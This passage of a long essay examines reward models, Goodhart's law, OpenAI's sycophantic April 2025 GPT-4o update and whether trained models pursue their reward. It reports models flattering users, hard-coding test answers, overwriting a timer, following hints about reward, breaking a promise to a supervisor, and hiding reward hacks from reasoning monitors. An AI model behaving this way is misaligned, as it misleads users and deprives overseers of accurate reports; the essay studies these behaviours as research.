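The correction did not reliably fix the reward models' tendency to agree with the user. On one set of reasoning tasks, it cut the rate at which Skywork on Qwen 8B followed a user's wrong suggestion from 37% to 16%. But where the reward model had been wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it followed the user also fell, from 57% to 17%. On mathematics, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions more often after the correction than before. Because users are sometimes right, a correction that reduces agreement in general also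 reduces correct agreement.

Fein and colleagues found all of these faults without training a policy. From Goodhart's law alone, a developer would have expected some fault to show up under optimisation, but could not have predicted that the newer models would penalise length or that a short hedge would lower the score so much. Psychometricians ask what affects a test's scores and whether the same things affect them in every group. Those questions are more useful here than a general warning.

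### Accuracy is a measure too

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Developers want a reward model that trains a good policy, and accuracy is only a proxy for that, though it is easy to treat it as the reward model's quality. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, warned that people were assuming an unproven link between reward scores and the quality of the trained model. They noted that reward models often reached only 60–75% accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

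Frick, Li and colleagues tested the link with real users in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. The researchers used each set of scores to train a separate copy of Llama by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the copies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

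Five of the copies scored higher than the original Llama, and the other four scored slightly lower. The reward models with higher scores on the first version of RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. However, the researchers had chosen popular models with high RewardBench scores, so the differences between them were small. A negative correlation among only nine top models is weak evidence about whether RewardBench can separate good reward models from bad ones.

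Accuracy on a different test set predicted the trained policies' results much better. Frick and colleagues measured how well each reward model predicted earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, and this accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' results. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one category. However, the votes used to measure accuracy came from the same website as those used to judge the policies. If its visitors liked a certain style, a reward model that gave that style higher scores would predict their votes well and also train policies they voted for. The correlations fell slightly when the researchers adjusted the results for style.

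### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability, and A is better than B. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly. But reinforcement learning adjusts an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average, which is 0.01 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. The initial update is therefore 40 times larger with the second model.

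Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of scores over a policy's own answers the reward variance. They prove that when it is low, training is slow however accurate the reward model is. If the gaps between all the scores were too small, the developer could multiply the scores by a constant. This would not help with a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes, but very different scores to answers it almost never writes.

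They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold model, so their results have the same limits as other gold-model experiments. One of their reward models ranked every pair as the gold model did, but they had shrunk the differences between its scores. Training on it raised the gold reward more slowly than training on models that ranked only about two-thirds of pairs correctly. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

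Razin and colleagues found that after one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which included a perfectly accurate model built to make learning slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where gold reward under the less accurate proxies levelled off sooner and could fall. For best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

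Reward variance alone would be just as misleading. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking could have been right for every policy.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose answers it is tested on. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on answers from a standard dataset, and it correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, correctly ranked 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs. A developer who saw only the results on the dataset pairs would have chosen the first, although reward models of that kind trained the policy poorly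 and tended to cause reward hacking.

### Biases that nobody tested for

Correcting a known bias can make another one worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against the Llama-based Skywork reward model, and subtracted a length penalty from the score. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on the factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed this way in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

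The researchers' explanation for the rise in confidence is that the length penalty discouraged hedges, which take up words, and the reward model already scored confident answers higher. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain this way, because it was much larger than the rise in confidence. Some of it may have come from answering in fewer words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the correction a success.

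Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can rule out the possibility that correcting one bias in a reward model will change another bias or make the policy's answers worse. They describe four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting policies. In the first, the correction works cleanly. In the second, the policy improves overall but a second bias also changes. In the third, a second bias changes and the answers get worse. In the fourth, the correction itself makes the answers worse. Any benchmark that uses those test answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a simplified mathematical setting and shows only that such cases exist, not how often a good benchmark result will mislead developers.

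To tell the cases apart, a developer has to train policies with and without the correction, compare the quality of their answers, and check whether other unwanted features have changed. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on reducing biases, and none reported all of it. Twelve reported better answers from the trained policy but didn't track enough other features to show that the bias hadn't moved elsewhere.

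Even this check depends on a list of features. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and acknowledge that passing would establish only "no substitution within the measured panel". People can list only the features they have noticed or thought of, but training favours any answer that scores highly, whatever the reason. For example, no one had studied the effect of answer order in reward models until Fein and colleagues looked for it in 2026, although the DeBERTa model that showed it most strongly had been available since 2023.

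## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers had known for years that a model trained on human approval can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear, but OpenAI's launch checks did not test for this. Optimisation pressure can explain how training produced such a model, but people decided to launch it, so the case may also involve reification.

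### The update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the update's rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see problems with the model's behaviour. Late that night they tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

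Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the plan "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a more dangerous exchange, in which a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

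OpenAI's intended objective clearly excluded sycophancy, since its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks. That reward model would have learned from ratings of single answers rather than comparisons between two.

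A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. The user may have given it because the answer solved their problem or because it praised their business plan. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who co-wrote the original gold-model study and suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A paid rater judging an answer to a stranger's prompt has less reason to enjoy praise for the stranger's plan.

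OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose a policy can give a frank answer or a flattering one, and the total reward is a weighted average of a primary score and an approval score.

| Answer | Primary score | Approval score | Reward with 20% weight on approval | Reward with 50% weight on approval |
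| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty constant is 0.2, the best policy gives the flattering answer 20% of the time with the smaller weight on approval and 73% of the time with the larger one. The primary reward model scores the frank answer higher by the same margin in both cases.

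It is less certain how much of the real update's behaviour came from the new signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and noted that the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. To measure the signal's effect, OpenAI would have to compare training runs with and without it, and its account includes no such comparison.

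### Choosing a version to launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. In what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff also talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Some of these testers said the update "felt" slightly off.

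OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because of testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Goodhart's law explains why training on approval produced a flattering model, but not why OpenAI released it after some of its own testers had expressed doubts. Reification may explain the release, if those who made the decision treated users' approval as though it were the quality of the answers.

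However, the launch process added its own optimisation pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing the winner of such a test resembles best-of-n sampling, with whole models in place of answers. If one candidate flattered users more than the others, the test would have favoured it for that reason, whatever the staff believed about approval.

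### Whether OpenAI mistook approval for quality

OpenAI based its decision on the measures, as people do in surrogation, when they mistake a measure for the goal. But there is evidence that its staff still knew the difference.

OpenAI writes that it treats offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is". This is weak evidence of what staff thought before the launch, because the company published it a week after the failure, when the difference between the proxy and actual usefulness was obvious. The vibe checks are better evidence, because OpenAI was already using them to catch problems that "automated evals or A/B tests might miss". Its staff must therefore have known that those measures were incomplete.

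Whitehead's error, mistaking an abstraction for a concrete thing, therefore describes what happened poorly. James's is closer, because a person can know exactly what a number represents and still act as though nothing else matters. But it does not fit fully either, because OpenAI considered the testers' doubts before overruling them.

Lambert gives a more sympathetic explanation. Developers check perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and new models often seem strange in ways that are hard to describe. If a company held back every model that made a tester uneasy, it might release very few. On this view, OpenAI weighed a vague complaint against a lot of favourable evidence and made the wrong decision. Lambert adds that researchers' habit of trusting "the measurable over the gut check" makes such decisions harder.

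Whether the decision was reasonable depends partly on how vague the complaint was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team also said that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. These accounts are compatible if the team's discussion never became a formal finding, but the complaint was more specific than "slightly off" suggests.

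Launching also carried a greater risk than waiting, which would have delayed an improvement by a few weeks if the testers were wrong. If they were right, launching would expose many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users to the fault. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The decision therefore looks careless even without hindsight, but OpenAI could have been careless without confusing approval with quality.

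The discussions before the launch could help distinguish poor judgement from reification. Staff weighing the evidence would have asked whether the A/B test could detect the problem the testers had noticed. If they had come to treat approval as quality, they would have taken the A/B result as proof that the testers were wrong. OpenAI's stated reason for launching fits reification slightly better, but OpenAI gave it afterwards, so it cannot establish what staff thought at the time.

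Some people in AI suspected a third explanation, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert rejects this, saying that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for its product team. Both accounts may be right, because they describe different employees. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is some evidence against a deliberate choice, although public ridicule gave the company a reason to withdraw it even if the flattery was deliberate.

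### A launch test with the same fault as the training signal

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. It could show whether training had made people like the answers, but not whether people liked them for being useful or for being flattering.

Suppose staff think an update has a 10% chance of being sycophantic. They expect testers to complain about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones, so a complaint raises the chance to 40%. The update then passes its A/B test. If staff expect 90% of sound updates to pass but only 30% of sycophantic ones, the chance falls to 18%, and they may reasonably decide to launch. But if users enjoy flattery and 90% of sycophantic updates also pass, the result is no evidence either way and the chance stays at 40%.

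Staff could understand that approval is only a proxy and still make this mistake by counting the A/B result as independent evidence. Passing more offline evaluations of mathematics and coding would not have helped either, because a sycophantic model can do well on them.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment with the same overlap. The researchers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions from users, giving this reward a moderate weight in one version and a large weight in another. They compared both with the original on real users, using at least a million prompts per version. The more weight the reward had in training, the more Love reactions the chatbot received, but the version with the large weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers noticed this when they read the answers. A developer who looked only at the number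 of Love reactions would have chosen that version.

Users' approval of a model's answers can also rise while the answers' effect on them gets worse. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study in *Science* which found that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others. The answers also increased people's trust in the AI and their preference for it.

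The complaints after the launch seem to conflict with the A/B result, since both came from users. Users may have enjoyed the compliments at first and become irritated as they were repeated. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained may also have been a minority. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, its average ratings could have stayed high even as the harm became obvious.

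### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. These measures would make it harder to overrule testers, as the company did in April, but they do not by themselves stop training from rewarding flattery.

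The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

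OpenAI changed its training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

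These falls are large, but OpenAI had trained the model to reduce the quantity being measured. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that less blatant flattery is a real improvement, but warns that such training may eventually produce flattery that people do not notice. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and testing, its tests would miss any flattery that the method missed in training.

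In October 2026, Google reported a clear example of a misleading fall in mentions of reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, but signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google took this as evidence that the pressure had caused the fall.

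Outside tests provide some support for OpenAI's results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. These tests are related to sycophancy but do not measure it directly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, adds an evaluation of emotional reliance that was not part of the launch process in April.

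Many users complained that GPT-5 had lost the rapport they had with GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought the older model back for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. The complaints do not show that GPT-5 was worse for these users, just as the good A/B results in April had not shown that HH was better for them.

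In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also said it watches whether people return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is closer to reification than anything in OpenAI's account of the launch, because it treats returning as proof of usefulness. People had also been more likely to return to HH. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT had found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

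## Whether a trained model pursues its own score

A trained policy is a network that training has adjusted, and its aims, if it has any, are a matter of fact rather than stipulation. People often describe reward as the thing a trained model is trying to get, so a policy may seem able to mistake its reward for good answers, as the people who approved the GPT-4o update could have done with users' approval. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines intelligence mathematically and stipulates that its idealised agent has the goal "simply to maximise the amount of reward it receives". *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) concludes more generally that maximising future reward is a reinforcement learning agent's primary objective.

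### Reward as a training signal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner attacked that conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument starts from what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, after the policy takes an action,

change in the weights = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more probable

The reward only scales the change to the network's weights, and a negative reward reverses that change. The network need not receive the reward as an input or contain anything that represents it.

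Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that preceded it, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. The AI would most easily come to want reward if it already acted on thoughts about reward, because training could then strengthen that tendency.

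Training favours policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner denies that it must therefore favour policies that pursue reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a policy that pursues red objects as strongly as one that pursues reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. Some theorems guarantee that learning eventually produces a reward-maximising policy, but they assume that the agent explores everything. Turner points out that such a learning process would send you across the world to try a highly rewarding drug for the first time.

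People who call reward "the model's objective" can therefore commit Whitehead's error by placing inside the network an objective that belongs to the mathematical description of training. This shorthand is harmless until a conclusion depends on it, such as the prediction that a capable model will take control of its own reward signal. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that fewer people make the mistake than Turner thinks. Turner says he made it himself, even after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of his claims. As its title suggests, the people who design the training do aim at reward.

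### Agents that predict their reward

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, objected that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Suppose a grader misjudges one task in twenty. A policy that always does the task properly gets the reward on 95% of tasks, but one that predicts the grader's verdict could get it on all of them, so updates on the other 5% would favour predicting the grader. Christiano thought Turner's case needed reward to match task completion perfectly, which is an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that a small advantage in reward may not decide the outcome. For example, regularisation penalises some networks more than others, so it can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

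Turner limited his thesis to training methods that don't use a model of the environment. Some systems do plan over reward, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which is rewarded for winning and searches for moves with the best predicted chance of winning. Jacob Cannell argued in the comments that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change its values could also foresee the reward itself, and would normally pursue it. Turner compared such an agent to people who avoid a vice because they know they would become addicted. He expected agents to care about reward somewhat, but only as a secondary aim.

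A training method that has no model of the environment can also produce a network that acts as though it had one. For example, an experimenter might train networks to choose between two levers, only one of which pays out. If the left lever pays out, a network with no memory learns to pull it, and once its weights are frozen, it keeps pulling it even after the experimenter moves the payout to the right lever. A network that remembers its recent payouts, and was trained while the payout moved many times, switches levers after a few failures even with its weights frozen. The same update rule produced both networks, but only the one with a memory uses reward to decide what to do next.

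### Gaming a task and seeking reward

By 2025 language models often exploited flaws in their tasks, for example by writing a test's expected answer into a program instead of solving the problem. When people asked Turner whether this refuted his thesis, he replied in December 2025 that the term "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce something that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner held that almost all the observed cases were specification gaming and so did not refute his thesis. He cited an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude gradually towards tampering with its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

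Some cases are hard to classify. One commenter recalled a model that had to reduce a program's running time and overwrote the timer to read zero. This is specification gaming if the timer is an instrument that the reward function reads, but closer to reward optimisation if the timer is part of the function. The model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the word "reward" loosely, imitating text about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking it for its own sake.

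Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that training would strengthen task-related thoughts first, because an agent would learn about its task long before it learned about reward. Language models already have a concept of reward from the text they trained on, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

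He set a demanding test for that prediction. To refute it, a model that could either get reward or complete the task, but not both, would have to prefer reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. His 2022 definition of a reward optimiser required only the preference, so a model that reliably chose reward over the task but left the signal alone would fit that definition without refuting the new prediction.

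### Aiming at diamonds or at their evaluation

Turner separately considers what would happen if a model did aim at a score, using the example of a system meant to make as many diamonds as possible. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor's goal is a high estimate, a plan that fools the grader serves it as well as one that makes diamonds. The actor therefore searches for the grader's errors, and the grader has to avoid being fooled by any plan the actor can find.

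An agent that wants diamonds can also misjudge what its plans would produce. But overestimating a plan leaves it with fewer diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid ways of planning that are likely to mislead it. An actor that aims at the estimate would instead look for overestimated plans on purpose. The agent that wants diamonds might, for example, consider a few sensible plans and check them rather than search through every plan. If one plan in a million looks far better than it is, an agent that considers three plans will almost never encounter one, while an agent that draws five million at random will find at least one more than 99% of the time.

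Turner compares two people who love diamonds with an AI that wants only a high evaluation of how many diamonds there are. One person prefers pink diamonds and the other white, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while the AI would not. In another example, a man wants only to believe that he has acquired diamonds, so he studies psychology and neuroscience to learn how to deceive himself.

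This argument concerns what an agent aims at, and Turner does not extend it to grading an agent's behaviour during training. Best-of-n sampling and policy updates can also exploit a reward model's errors, as the gold-model experiments showed, even if the policy does not aim to exploit them.

Critics replied that Turner had considered the risk of fooling a grader but not the risk of instilling the wrong values. A mother who wants her child to value hard work may end up with a child who values difficulty and enrols in harder and harder courses as their grades get worse. Developers also have to judge a model's behaviour to instil any values, so their errors of judgement may end up in those values. Another critic pointed out that people fall for cults and strange ideologies while sincerely looking for the truth. An AI that searched through as many ideas as a whole society does might mislead itself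 just as often.

Turner accepts that an agent with good values can fool itself. A child who wanted to be more hardworking, for example, might let a friend operate on his brain. But such an agent is not searching for plans that would fool it, and Turner thinks slightly wrong values would do much less harm than a grader with one exploitable error. The critics have a good case that he underestimates how hard it is to instil values, but their objection is about which design is safer and does not affect the difference between the two aims. An actor that fools the grader need not believe anything false about diamonds, because it was never aiming at them.

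### Following a hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested whether a model would disobey its instructions to earn a reward. The model had to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicated that an odd number would earn the reward, contrary to the instructions. The tests compared the released version of OpenAI's o3 with early and late checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capabilities.

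The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model. It did so when the hint used words such as "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply obeying any conspicuous hint. It also decoded and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is hard to read. A warning that humans would review its reasoning did not entirely stop it from following the hint, and in some of these cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

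*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a related test. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. This comes close to Turner's original definition, because the model gave up the task for the reward. However, it is a single example in an artificial setting.

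Prompts like these are imperfect evidence because a model may guess that it is being tested. It may then do what it thinks the tester wants, or treat the hint as part of the puzzle. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. It would have passed as a model that serves users if judged only by its choice.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

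Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by changing a model's beliefs before the test. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's because it doesn't require the model to value reward for its own sake or to prefer reward to completing the task.

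The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as training manuals, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, which described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate an example. The measure is then

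grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

The documents must include someone who disagrees with the grader because of an effect the researchers call belief transfer. A model that learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions may infer that users want them too, and write them to help users. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and tested two other coding style choices.

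To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. In the comparison between the grader and users, for instance, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points in favour of the grader. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original gpt-oss-120b already did so.

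They then tested four checkpoints from the capabilities-focused o3 run. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew on average during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less consistent on some others.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

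| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the preferences of the grader and the leaders in the training documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents about a grader that rewarded task completion, but its rate was already close to that before it trained on any documents, so these documents did not make it less honest. The large change came from documents about a grader that rewarded honesty, which lowered the rate to 9% even though the leaders in them wanted the task done. The checkpoints differed similarly in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

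The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Other evidence suggests such training has limited effects. Researchers who trained the same two base models on exploitable coding tasks found that the models cheated frequently after training but often did little to look for exploits in unfamiliar settings. They seemed to have learned a set of tricks more than a general drive for reward.

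### How far the evidence goes

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the researchers tested its checkpoints mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. If it showed no gap in a new model, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

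The gap could also have grown without reward-seeking if later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled more of them. Højmark and colleagues examined these possibilities and found that neither adequately explained the results. The comparison with the other parties supports their finding, since better recall alone should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and EU law.

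There is also evidence from models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, changing the internal activity that represented the grader altered the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. At least some of this model's behaviour in training therefore depended on a representation of the grader. This is compatible with Turner's account but not required by it.

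In 2025 Marks and colleagues used similar documents to teach a model about biases in reward models. The model came to exploit biases that it had not been trained to exploit, so direct reinforcement of each habit cannot explain its behaviour. It must have applied what it had learned about reward models to new cases. But the researchers had set out to build a model with a hidden objective, so the result shows only that a model can pursue a score in this way. It does not show that ordinary training leads a model to do so.

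These results don't refute Turner's December 2025 prediction, because the models mostly did what they predicted the grader would reward and did not tamper with the reward signal. The results do count against a stronger reading of his essay, that reward shapes a model but is not part of its aims.

It is also unclear whether such a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid modification and protect some other goal. The contrastive measure does not distinguish between these cases, and the commentary in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says of the late o3 checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is".

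Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward on a task is only one of several aims that training could favour for the same reasons. A model might instead seek the highest return on each action, which is the sum of later rewards, discounted for delay. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, such a model would take a reward of 1 now over 1.05 one step later, although waiting would give a higher total for the task. Another model might want developers to deploy it, and give up reward to make that more likely.

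One proposed test is to offer a model real control of its training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that pursues only its current reward should do so if it treats the offer as real, while a model that aims to be deployed might not. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, so they may not have any of these aims in a pure form.

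### Whether a policy can confuse the score with the goal

A policy that has only been shaped by training has no belief about its score, so it cannot be wrong about what the score represents. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The developers did not want this behaviour, but the agent had not mistaken its score for the thing the score was meant to measure.

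A reward-seeking model can distinguish the score from the intention behind it. In one run, the late o3 checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that being honest would make it fail them. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and broke the promise. The model behaved more like a manager who games a measure than one who surrogates, mistaking the measure for what it is meant to represent.

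Belief transfer is the closest thing to reification in these experiments. A model that sees the grader reward comprehensions and concludes that users want them is treating the measure as evidence of what it is meant to measure. That is normally a sensible inference, since developers design graders to reflect what people want. It would become reification if the model kept making it after learning that users wanted loops.

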